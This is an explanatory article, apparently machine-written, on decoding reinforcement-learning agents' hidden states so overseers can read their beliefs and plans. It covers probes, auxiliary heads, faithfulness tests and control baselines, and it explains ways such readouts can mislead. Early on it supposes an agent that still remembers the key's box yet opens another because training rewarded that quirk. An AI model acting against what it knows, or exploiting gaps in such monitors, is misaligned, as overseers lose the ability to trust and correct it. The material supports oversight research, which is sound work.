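# Decoder-based monitoring of a reinforcement-learning agent's internal state: what a readout can and cannot tell an overseer

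## What is an agent's hidden state, and what does it mean to decode it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Many agents also carry a memory from one moment to the next. This memory, called the hidden state, is a vector (a list of numbers), and a person cannot tell what the numbers stand for by looking at them. Decoder-based monitoring is an attempt to translate them while the agent runs. A second neural network, the decoder, turns the numbers into a label, a picture or a sentence for an overseer, the person or system that watches the agent and can stop or correct it.

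Suppose an agent is in a room with four boxes, colored red, blue, green and yellow. Someone drops a key into one of them in view of the agent's camera, then shuts all the lids. The agent goes down a corridor, comes back and opens one box. It earns a reward of 1 if the key is inside and 0 if not. This ends the episode, which is one full run of the task.

### Why the agent needs a memory

When the agent returns, the four shut boxes look the same wherever the key is. The task is partially observable because the environment's state includes the key's position but the camera image does not. An agent's policy is the rule that turns the information available to it into an action. A policy that uses only the current image finds the key one time in four. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the same problem for a robot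 navigating an office building, which without memory would do the same thing at every junction that looks alike.

Recurrent neural networks supply the memory. In the notation of Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, the agent updates its memory by

m(t+1) = f(x(t+1), m(t))

where x(t+1) is the new observation, m(t) is the old memory and f is a learned function, the same one at every step. A second learned function, the policy, reads m(t) and puts out the next action or a probability for each possible action. The vector m(t) is the hidden state. While the agent is in the corridor, x shows only walls, so whatever the hidden state holds about the key has to survive one application of f after another.

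Hidden states vary widely in size. Some of the agents in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) have a hidden state of 64 numbers. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, has a hidden state of 6,144 numbers, in three layers of 8 × 8 × 32 each.

### What the memory has to hold

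In theory, an ideal memory would contain the belief state, which is the probability distribution over possible states of the environment, given everything the agent has observed and done.

Suppose the agent never sees the key drop. Instead it can give up 0.05 of reward to look at a lamp, which flashes over the right box with probability 0.7 and over each wrong box with probability 0.1. The agent's belief starts at 0.25 for each box. A flash over red moves it to 0.7 for red and 0.1 for each of the others, and a second flash over red moves it to about 0.94 and 0.02. Red is the likeliest box after either flash, but the best action changes. After one flash, opening red earns 0.70 on average, while looking again (and once more if the second flash falls elsewhere) before opening earns about 0.75. After two flashes over red, another look would lower the average reward. An agent that remembered only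 "probably red" could not tell the two situations apart, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues reject the single likeliest state as a general basis for action and keep the whole distribution.

Their rule for updating the belief after action a and observation o is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arrival. The sum uses the old belief to give the probability of each state after the action, O weights each state by how likely the observation is there, and the division makes the total 1 again. Actions alone can therefore sharpen a belief. In a four-square corridor where a step east succeeds nine times in ten, their agent starts with a third of its belief on each of the three non-goal squares. After two steps east without reaching the goal,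 it has 0.74 of its belief on the easternmost square.

The belief state is sufficient for choosing actions, meaning that an agent that has it can't choose better by also using the rest of its history. Two flashes over red and then one over green leave the same belief as one over green and then two over red, so the agent can forget the order without choosing worse actions.

### Why reward does not make the memory readable

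A network need not store the belief in a form that people would recognise. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) work with the logarithm of the belief and show that a memory with a purely linear update can reproduce it exactly when the environment moves deterministically. The simplest such case is a key that stays where it is. The memory keeps a running score for each box, and every flash adds log 0.7 to the score of the box under the lamp and log 0.1 to each of the others. After two flashes over red, the scores are (−0.71, −4.61, −4.61, −4.61), which represent the same belief as the probabilities (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02).

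We can also multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix A. Each number in the agent's memory can then be a mix of all four scores, but if the update and the policy both undo A before they compute anything, the agent behaves exactly as before. It therefore earns the same reward whether its memory stores the scores separately or mixed together.

Leeftink and colleagues argue that a hidden state need not carry the whole belief either, only the part that the best action depends on. In continuous control, where actions are forces or torques, that part is the gradient of the value function, which measures how steeply the best achievable future cost changes as the true state changes.

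Experiments support some of this. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst trained recurrent networks to predict the future reward of each action, and measured during training how many bits of information the hidden state held about the belief. One of their tasks resembles the key task: the agent learns at the start which arm of a T-shaped maze holds a treasure, and must remember it until the end of a corridor 50 squares long. In this task the hidden state can hold at most 6.67 bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5, and none with fewer than 5 earned the maximal return. They then added randomly drifting variables that did not affect reward. The hidden state held less information about these variables as training went on, but did not lose all of it. With four of them, it still held more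 bits about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them.

Leeftink and colleagues have since found that an agent trained on reward alone can still encode much of the state. They trained agents with six kinds of recurrent network to steady an oscillating system from partial measurements, then fitted a linear map from the hidden state to the system's true state. The map explained 81 to 96 per cent of the variance. However, the system has only two state variables, so discarding either would have brought little benefit.

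*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that a plain hidden state may store evidence without storing how certain it is. In the paper's pilot, the agent waits or guesses under noise of unknown strength. A plain recurrent summary earned an average reward of 0.924, and a memory with an explicit uncertainty term earned 0.919. With three training runs each, the two are effectively tied, so training for reward put almost no pressure on the network to represent its uncertainty separately.

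The hidden state is most likely to contain facts that helped the agent get reward during training, and these may not include what an overseer wants to know.

### What an overseer hopes to find there

Suppose the key was put in the red box, but the agent opens the blue one. The agent may have forgotten the key's location while in the corridor and guessed. Or its hidden state may still have encoded "red" when it got back to the boxes, and it chose blue anyway because some quirk of training had rewarded opening the blue box. A recording of the episode would look the same in both cases, but they need different fixes, and the second should worry an overseer much more.

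Success is also hard to interpret. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) note that an agent's skill at climbing ladders and avoiding snakes does not show that it holds the information that five snakes are nearby. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other questions that performance scores leave open, including when an agent makes a long-term decision and under what circumstances its policy might fail.

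The hidden state may also show what an agent is about to do. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained small decoders to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Decoders that read the agent's memory did far better than decoders that read the board. The agent sees the entire board, so its memory held a plan and not just a record of things out of sight. An overseer with such a readout could step in before the push. Sokoban is a favourable case, though, because the agent's memory has the same grid layout as the board, so a decoder can read the plan for a square at the matching place.

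### Three ways to attach a decoder

A decoder is a learned map g from the hidden state to a readout, z(t) = g(m(t)). In the key task, the readout might be one of four colours, or a probability for each. To train the decoder, one runs the agent, records its hidden states and pairs each with the right answer. The simulator provides the answer for the key's position. For planned moves, the answer comes from the rest of the recording, because Bush and colleagues could label a square only after seeing what the agent went on to do there.

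Whether training a decoder changes the agent depends on where the gradients flow. A neural network learns by computing how its error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving each weight in the direction that lowers the error. These rates of change are the gradients, and the network computes them backwards from the output through everything that contributed to it. The decoder's error depends on its own weights and on m(t), which depends on the agent's weights. Training the decoder therefore also adjusts the agent's weights, unless the gradients are stopped before they reach the agent.

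In a frozen-agent decoder, a stop-gradient passes the agent's internal state m(t) to the decoder unchanged but blocks the decoder's gradients from reaching the agent. The agent therefore learns exactly as it would without the decoder. This means the decoder cannot train the agent to keep a fact it would not otherwise have kept. Das and colleagues built their question-answering decoder this way.

An auxiliary head is a decoder without the block, so the agent's weights are trained on both the reward and the decoder's error, with a coefficient that sets the balance. A head trained to identify the right box pushes f to preserve the box's colour in a form that is easy to decode, whether or not reward alone would have done so. The effect can be large. Leeftink and colleagues added a linear head that pulled the hidden state towards the value gradient. In their agent with an LSTM, a common type of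 recurrent network, the share of the true state's variance that a linear map could recover rose from 81 to 97 per cent. An overseer who uses such a head is therefore reading an agent that training has made more legible than reward alone would have.

A probe is a small decoder, often linear, that tests for one property. Its gradients normally stop at the hidden state, as in a frozen-agent decoder. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues have 160 weights, which map the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square to one of five labels: "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never".

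### Decodable, used, faithful

Information is decodable if a trained decoder recovers it from the hidden state more accurately than a baseline without the hidden state can. Suppose a decoder identifies the box that holds the key in 95 of 100 episodes, and a second decoder, given only the current camera image, is right in 25. The key's position is then decodable. But if the red lid never fully closes and the image alone shows where the key is, both decoders score well, and the result is not evidence about the agent's memory.

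An agent uses information in its hidden state if changing that information changes what the agent does. A hidden state can also hold information that plays no part in the choice of action. For instance, it might contain two traces of the key's position, one that the decoder has learned to find and another that the policy uses. The decoder would then report the position correctly every time, but from a trace that doesn't affect the agent's actions. Roy and colleagues object that a decoder shows that information is present in the agent's state, but not whether the agent's behaviour draws on it. Testing this requires an intervention, such as overwriting the pattern for "red" with the pattern for "blue" and seeing which box the agent opens.

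Roy and colleagues define two measures of how well a readout matches behaviour. One, correlational faithfulness, is how closely the agent's behaviour agrees with the readout when nobody interferes. It is high if, for example, the agent nearly always opens the red box after the readout is "red". They measured it in a virtual building where an agent had to fetch one of four ducks from four rooms, using the probability that the readout gave to whichever room the agent entered next. The measure does not depend on whether the duck was in that room. Suppose someone moves the key from the red box to the blue one while the agent is in the corridor. If the readout stays at "red" and the agent opens the red box, the readout is wrong about the key but still faithful to the agent.

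Causal faithfulness is the degree to which an agent's behaviour follows the readout when someone changes it. For example, an experimenter might replace "red" with "blue" and check whether the agent opens the blue one. In the duck task, Roy and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen room at the start of each trial and counted how often the agent went there next.

An ordinary decoder cannot pass this test, because its output goes only to the overseer and editing it has no effect on the agent. The readout can affect behaviour only if it goes back into f as an input, and Roy and colleagues propose a way of training an agent to depend on it. An agent whose decoder fails the test may still use the information that the decoder displays. Overwriting "red" in m(t) might well send the agent to another box, even though overwriting "red" in z(t) leaves m(t) unchanged.

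## How is a decoder trained to describe an agent, and how much can it read?

Das and colleagues trained a decoder to answer English questions about a room, using only the hidden state of an agent that had explored it. They repeated this with several agents. All the agents explored well, but the decoder could name the objects in the room from only some agents' hidden states.

### Asking an agent questions

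The room is L-shaped and simulated in 3D. In each episode, the simulator randomly places up to 20 objects in it, drawn from 50 shapes (such as chairs, teddies and helicopters) and 10 colours. The agent receives a first-person image at every step and earns a reward of 1 when it visits an object for the first time. Once it has visited them all, the rewards become available again. Each episode lasts 900 steps. The reward does not depend on what the objects are.

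An image-processing network turns each image into a vector. An LSTM then updates its hidden state using that vector, the previous action and the previous reward, and the policy chooses an action based on the hidden state.

The decoder is a second LSTM. It answers a question such as "What shape is the green object?" in four steps:

1. A small language network turns the question into a vector.
2. The decoder starts with the agent's hidden state as its own memory, in place of a blank one.
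3. It runs for 12 steps and receives the question vector again at each of them.
4. Two further layers turn its final state into a probability for each word it knows. The likeliest word is the answer.

The simulator supplies the correct answer, and the decoder's loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(correct word). If the object is a teddy and the decoder gives "teddy" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the agent.

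Das and colleagues scored the decoder's answer at the last step of the episode. The green object may have been out of view for hundreds of steps by then, so the decoder could find its shape only if the agent had kept it in memory.

The experiment compared five set-ups. One agent was a plain LSTM trained on reward alone. Two others also learned to predict what they would see next, using an extra network that started from the hidden state and ran up to 16 steps ahead, given only the agent's actions. In the agent with CPC|A (action-conditional contrastive predictive coding), this network learned to tell the true future view from views taken from other episodes. In the SimCore agent, it learned to generate the future image. Gradients from these predictions reached the agent, unlike those from the decoder. A fourth agent had no stop-gradient, so its decoder was an auxiliary head. The fifth set-up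 was a question-only baseline that received blank images, which shows how well a decoder can do by guessing from the question alone.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for four of the nine kinds of question. Most figures have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points.

| Set-up | All questions | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Colour of an object near another | One comparison question |
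|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 70 |
| Plain LSTM | 31 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 70 |
| Contrastive prediction (CPC) | 32 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 70 |
| SimCore | 60 | 72 | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| No stop-gradient | 63 | 96 | 81 | 72 | 76 |

### What the accuracies mean

With SimCore, the decoder scored 72 per cent on the shape question and 73 per cent on one of the comparison questions, which ask whether two colours or two shapes are equally common in the room. A decoder with no view of the room scores 4 per cent on the shape question and 70 per cent on the comparison, because one of the comparison's two possible answers is right much more often. So the hidden state accounts for 68 points of the first score and only 3 of the second.

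*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same problem. Its decoder predicts an agent's next position from the agent's memory and chosen action. At a fork in the path, a baseline that always guesses the most common next position is wrong 46 per cent of the time. The decoder is wrong 17 per cent of the time for a recurrent agent, but does no better than the baseline for an agent without memory. Most of the environment is corridor, where the next position is easy to predict, so the error averaged over all positions is 5 per cent or less for every agent, including the one without memory. An overseer who looked only at the average would think the decoder could read all of these agents equally well.

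An agent can also behave well and still yield a poor readout. The plain LSTM agent visited every object more than once per episode, so it had seen everything it needed to answer the questions, but the decoder named shapes no better from its hidden state than from blank images. The decoder did a little better on counting questions, scoring 34 and 38 per cent against 24 for the baseline. This makes sense because the reward requires the agent to find objects it has not visited, but not to identify their shapes.

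Das and colleagues tested whether a stronger decoder would help by letting it run for more steps. With SimCore, accuracy rose up to 12 steps and then fell. Accuracy never rose above chance with the plain LSTM, so they concluded that this agent's hidden state lacked the information in a useful form. The SimCore result shows that a weak decoder can understate what an agent has stored, but comparing agents with the same decoder is still informative.

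A readout may also fail because of the kind of decoder used. The CPC|A agent was close to the baseline on most questions, but Das and colleagues also trained another decoder to draw the room from above, and that decoder drew a better map from the CPC|A agent than from the plain LSTM. The CPC|A agent had stored something about the room's layout that the question decoder could not turn into answers.

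Removing the stop-gradient raised accuracy on shapes from SimCore's 72 per cent to 96, but the overall score rose only from 60 to 63, which is within the margin of error. The agent trained on the answers scored 60 per cent on questions such as "Is there a cushion?", below SimCore's 72. Das and colleagues suggest that the different questions and the exploration task compete during training.

They also tested whether the decoder could answer questions about combinations absent from its training. For example, they removed every blue table from the training questions but kept blue cars and green tables. With SimCore, the decoder did much better than chance on the missing combinations, though worse than on the familiar ones. This matters for monitoring because an overseer can't list every situation in advance. When they repeated the main experiment in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, without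 retuning anything, SimCore again did much better than the other two agents.

Researchers have since used similar decoders on agents built from language models, where the decoder reads the network's internal activations instead of a recurrent hidden state. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that navigates a fully visible grid. Given a pair of coordinates, the decoder predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. As the grid grew, the decoder found the exact squares of the agent and the goal less often, but its mistakes stayed close to the true positions.

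How much a decoder can read also depends on when it reads the agent's state. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a decoder identifies the agent's exact square among 39 in 34.8 per cent of cases before the model writes out its reasoning and in 13.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 2.56 per cent by chance. The decoder's top guess is at most one step off in 95.5 per cent of cases before the reasoning and in 60.8 per cent afterwards. Whether the agent is carrying a key is much easier to decode than its position, but the decoder's accuracy on this also falls after the reasoning.

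### Reading out a picture

A decoder can also produce an image. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, trained one to draw a top-down map of a simulated city from the memory of a network whose only views of the city were first-person. The map decoder's gradients did not reach the network. When a new building came into view, it appeared on the decoded map and stayed there after it went out of view.

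Gregor and colleagues' comparison of training objectives may explain the poor answers from the CPC|A agent. Contrastive prediction gave the most accurate readout of the agent's position but a poor map. They suspect that a network can tell the true future view from false ones by keeping track of where it is, without storing what the rest of the city looks like. How information is arranged can also matter as much to a decoder as whether it is there. When they tried a memory that stores all its past vectors, the decoder produced worse maps than it did from a memory that compresses the past, although the complete record almost certainly held the information.

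Decoders like these need labels, but if the overseer wants to see a future the agent is imagining, there may be no record of it to use as a label. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to train a decoder without such labels. They used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules.

The network has an encoder, a recurrent layer that runs several times, and a decoder that draws the result. The researchers gave it the first board and trained it to draw a later one, such as the fourth. It could do this by working out the second and third boards on the way, but the training did not require that. After training, they fed the intermediate hidden states into the same decoder to see whether it would draw the second and third boards.

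They scored the pictures as follows. Let p₁ … pₙ be the pictures decoded from the intermediate states and s₁ … s_K the true boards, of which the first and last do not count. The score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ c(pᵢ, sⱼ) / min(n, K − 2)

where j runs from 2 to K − 1. The credit c is 1 if at least 95 per cent of the pixels agree, 0.5 if they agree but another picture has already matched that board, and 0 otherwise. With four boards and two pictures, the score is 1 if the pictures match the two middle boards, 0.75 if both match the same one, and 0.5 if only one picture matches.

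Networks that ran for two, three and four steps scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.93 on average. The network learned the middle boards first. In the three-step version, it reached 98 per cent accuracy on the third board about 2,800 training steps before the fourth, and on the second about 5,500 steps before. This suggests that the network was computing one board from another.

Wichers and colleagues' high scores depended on using the same weights at every step and on training the encoder and decoder together to reproduce the first board. This training encourages the network to represent boards the same way throughout. The three-step score fell to 0.40 without the shared weights and to 0.56 without the extra training. The network scored 0.74 when it had to cover three steps of the game in two of its own.

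Some of these scores also rely on adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real boards from decoded ones while the decoder learns to fool it. This raised the score in the three-in-two case from 0.15 to 0.71, but it rewards the decoder for boards that look real even if they are wrong. Wichers and colleagues could check the decoded boards against the true ones, which an overseer usually could not do with a picture of an imagined future. When Wichers and colleagues tried their idea on a larger network trained on chess, it did not work.

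### Translating what agents tell each other

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other messages, each a vector of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross a junction without crashing. A message might give a car's coordinates or signal that the car is entering the junction, but nobody can tell which from the numbers.

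Andreas and colleagues proposed that a message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. If xₐ is what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes, Bayes' rule gives the belief after message z:

β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′ₐ) p(x′ₐ, x_b)

The sum runs over everything the speaker might have observed. For the agents, p(z | xₐ) comes from their policy. For people, Andreas and colleagues estimated it from transcripts of humans playing the same game. The distance between a message z and a phrase z′ is

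q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over the contexts in which the two might be used. The translation is the human phrase with the smallest distance.

Suppose an agent in the key task sends a message that leaves the listener with probabilities of 0.7 for the red box and 0.1 for each of the other three boxes. "It's red" leads human listeners to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and "probably red" leads them to (0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13). The divergence is 0.46 for "it's red" and 0.02 for "probably red", so the method selects "probably red", which preserves the agent's uncertainty.

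A translation that matches beliefs can still lead the listener to act incorrectly. Andreas and colleagues give the example of one language with a word for each of three shapes and another with only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever for a large or a small shape. The closest description of a hexagon is "many", but only "few" guarantees the right lever, so a translator that aimed for the right action would have to say something false. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents, which an overseer also needs to do.

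This choice provably limits the loss of reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is at most D, an ideal listener who hears the translation loses at most √(2D) on average. This bound is about 0.19 for "probably red" but 0.96 for "it's red", and a bound that high guarantees almost nothing.

In the driving game, Andreas and colleagues gave a simulated human listener a message translated by belief matching and two possible situations, and asked which situation the message came from. The listener chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It was correct 77 per cent of the time with messages from real people, and 45 per cent with a standard translation method, which picks the phrase that people use most often in the same situations. Belief matching did better in simpler games where the speaker had to identify a colour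 or a bird.

The method can only choose among phrases that people used while playing the same game. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) needed no such phrases in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. Their agents described photographs to each other in strings of six symbols, and they trained a translation system on those strings and a separate collection of English captions, without pairing the two. The system's translations scored between 6 and 9 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference, while translations of random messages scored 0.07. The system usually named the main object but missed details. Agents trained from different random starting points developed different languages, so an overseer may need a new translator each time an agent is retrained.

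### Training the agent to describe itself

An auxiliary head can produce sentences too. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, added one to agents in small gridworlds. Their method, STRAT, trains the agent to predict a 90-token description of its own situation at every step. The description's five lines give the agent's position and heading, its goal, its current subgoal, its last action and whether that helped, and what it is carrying. Only 24 of the 90 tokens vary, and the rest are fixed wording such as "I am at position". A head that had learned only the template would therefore get 73 per cent of the tokens right.

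The head's loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the tokens,

L_ST = E[ (1/90) Σ −log p(correct token | h) ]

where h is the vector that the policy also reads. The agent's full training objective is to minimise

L = L_PG + c_v L_V − c_e H + λ L_ST

L_PG trains the policy. L_V trains the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. H rewards the agent for varying its actions. λ, which Nasir and colleagues set to 1, is the weight on the description term. Without that term, this is PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

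Most of the labels come from the simulator, including the goal, which the agent is never told. The exception is the label "closer" or "farther", which is based on whether the critic's estimate of future reward rose or fell after the last action. This label therefore describes the agent's own assessment, not its distance from the goal.

Nasir and colleagues tested STRAT on 60 tasks, 15 in each of four groups, with ten training runs per task. The agents had a Transformer-XL memory, which looks back over stored activations from earlier steps. In the easiest group, where the goal object is already on the grid, STRAT and plain PPO did equally well. In the second group, where the agent first has to make the object, STRAT earned higher returns on all 15 tasks, often by a large margin. In the third, where the agent also has to place objects side by side, STRAT did better on 40 per cent of the tasks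 and neither method solved the rest. Neither method solved the fourth and hardest group, where the agent has to line up objects before it can make the one it needs. They also ran STRAT with a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, but show results for only two tasks.

The position and action lines seem to have helped most. On one task, an agent that predicted only its goal and subgoal had a mean return of about 0.1, while one that predicted only its position and last action did well. If each agent trained on a single task, as the separate learning curves suggest, its goal line was the same in every episode. The head could then memorize that line, and an overseer would see the correct goal regardless of what the agent was doing.

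Nasir and colleagues trained probes on saved copies of the agents to see how the head had changed them, measuring how much data a probe needed to learn each fact. Probes trained on the STRAT agents easily learned whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached, while those trained on the PPO agents learned very little about either. As with the head that Leeftink and colleagues added, the readout is clearer partly because the head has changed the agent.

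### Decoding where a foraging agent will go

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used linear decoders to look for memory and planning in an agent that forages for food and water while avoiding predators. The world is a 96 × 96 grid with a new layout each episode, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. Its memory is a GRU with a hidden state of 512 numbers.

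Each time offset, such as 50 steps ahead or 20 steps back, has its own linear map from the 512 numbers to two coordinates. The maps were fitted on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter, because hidden states from neighbouring steps are so similar that a random split would put near-copies of the test data in the training data.

The maps recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. They could not recover positions relative to the direction the agent was facing. In a later article about the same work, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the readout of future positions a strong sign of planning. The evidence is weaker than that, because the current position partly predicts future ones. For example, an agent at the eastern edge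 of the grid can only stay there or move west. A decoder given only the current position would show how much of the result this explains.

During training, an auxiliary head also had to predict the agent's current position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without this head, the linear decoders fell to chance for both past and future positions. Those agents also did worse in large arenas, but in small ones they could apparently forage just as well without keeping a record of their position that the decoders could read.

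## Does the readout show what the agent believes, or what the decoder has learned?

Most of the decoders described so far learned from the true state of a simulator, such as the shape of the green object or the layout of the city. Such a decoder estimates P(world | hidden state), the probability of each state of the world given the agent's hidden state, under the conditions in the decoder's training data. The agent may be acting on quite different probabilities.

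### One hidden state, two readouts

Suppose the agent in the key task sees the key drop into the red box and goes down the corridor. While it is away, with probability p, someone takes the key out and drops it into one of the four boxes at random, possibly the red one again. The agent sees none of this, so when it returns, its hidden state is the same whether or not the key has moved.

We now train a decoder on many of these episodes, with the key's true position as the label. If h is the agent's hidden state on its return, the key is in the red box with probability

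P(red | h) = 1 − p + p/4

and in each of the other boxes with probability p/4. The decoder's average cross-entropy loss is lowest when its output matches these frequencies. The best possible decoder therefore gives red a probability of 0.925 if p is 0.1, and 0.625 if p is 0.5. An overseer who attached both decoders to the same agent would get two readouts from one hidden state, and the difference would come entirely from the decoders' training data.

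The agent's own expectations show in its behaviour. Suppose it can look at the lamp again, which reduces its reward by 0.05, and the lamp flashes over the correct box seven times in ten. If the agent gives the red box a probability of 0.925, it should open that box at once, because a flash over another box would not change its choice. If it gives the red box a probability of 0.625, such a flash would change its choice, and looking once before opening raises its average reward from 0.625 to 0.65. An agent trained on the task where keys never move will open the red box without looking, however often keys move in the decoder's training data.

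A decoder can also pick up evidence that the agent ignores. Suppose the blue lid sits slightly crooked whenever someone has moved the key into the blue box. The crooked lid leaves a trace in the agent's hidden state, but the agent never learned what it means, so it opens the red box. The decoder was trained on the key's true positions, so it learns to associate the trace with "blue". It therefore outputs "blue" even though the agent believes the key is in the red box. An overseer could easily conclude that the agent knows where the key is and is avoiding it on purpose.

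### Labels taken from the agent

One way around this is to label the hidden states with something the agent produced. The "closer" and "farther" labels in STRAT come from the agent's estimate of future reward, and Bush and colleagues took theirs from the agent's later moves.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also uses later moves, training a decoder to predict up to ten of a gridworld agent's recorded moves from the model's activations. The decoder outputs the whole sequence at once. If it predicted the moves one at a time, it could use its early guesses to work out a plausible continuation, and a coherent route might then come from the decoder instead of the agent. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations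 from afterwards. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a route across a grid often repeats the same move.

Labels like these tie the decoder to the agent, but they reveal less about what the agent believes. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the same left turn at a junction could follow from comparing two paths, from a stored response or from a local rule. Likewise, a decoder trained on the agent's choice of box outputs "red" both for an agent that remembers where the key is and for one that always opens the red box. A high value estimate shows that the agent expects to find the key, but not where. An overseer who wants to know what the agent believes about the key still needs labels about the key, and must also check that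 the decoder did not get its answers from something other than that belief.

### Could the decoder answer without the agent?

The simplest check is a baseline without the hidden state, like the question-only decoder of Das and colleagues.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how much this can change the interpretation. Its agent, the language model Qwen3-8B, reads a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Linear probes predict the decision from the model's activations. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading because speaking is right in only about 13 per cent of cases, so a probe that always answered "silent" would score well.

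Before the model wrote out any reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. Their margins of error overlap, so these scores don't establish that the model had begun to make up its mind. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. When a version of the model was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, its decision was decodable from the prompt onwards, at 0.997 against 0.621 for the words alone.

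The 0.976 was measured after the model had written its reasoning, and Mendi and Bent warn that a late probe may just recover what the text already contains. Their baseline used only the input. Comparing the probe with a classifier given both the input and the reasoning would show how much the activations add.

Probes were also trained on shuffled labels to see how high they could score by chance. One probe classified which of five kinds of knowledge gap the conversation contained. Guessing should give 0.20, but with shuffled labels the probe reached about 0.29. The real probe scored 0.506 before the reasoning, well above the shuffled-label score, and 0.335 at the end, only slightly above it.

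### Could the decoder have memorised the answers?

A baseline without the hidden state does not rule out memorisation by the decoder. Suppose the key task takes place in 200 rooms, and in each room the key is always in the same box. A large decoder could identify the room from the hidden state and supply the box it learned for that room in its own training, even if the agent had never connected the room with the box.

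Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to read the word's part of speech from the vector. For comparison, they also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

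A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes at the time, did not reliably help.

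In the key task, the equivalent would be to give each of the 200 rooms a random colour and train an identical decoder to report it. If this second decoder succeeds, the original decoder's accuracy on the real key could also come from memorisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the answer to this concern. Researchers have also adapted them to test for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will work when patched in elsewhere. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To control for this, researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled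 control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. An agent's decoder needs the same check if what it predicts depends on how much of the episode has passed.

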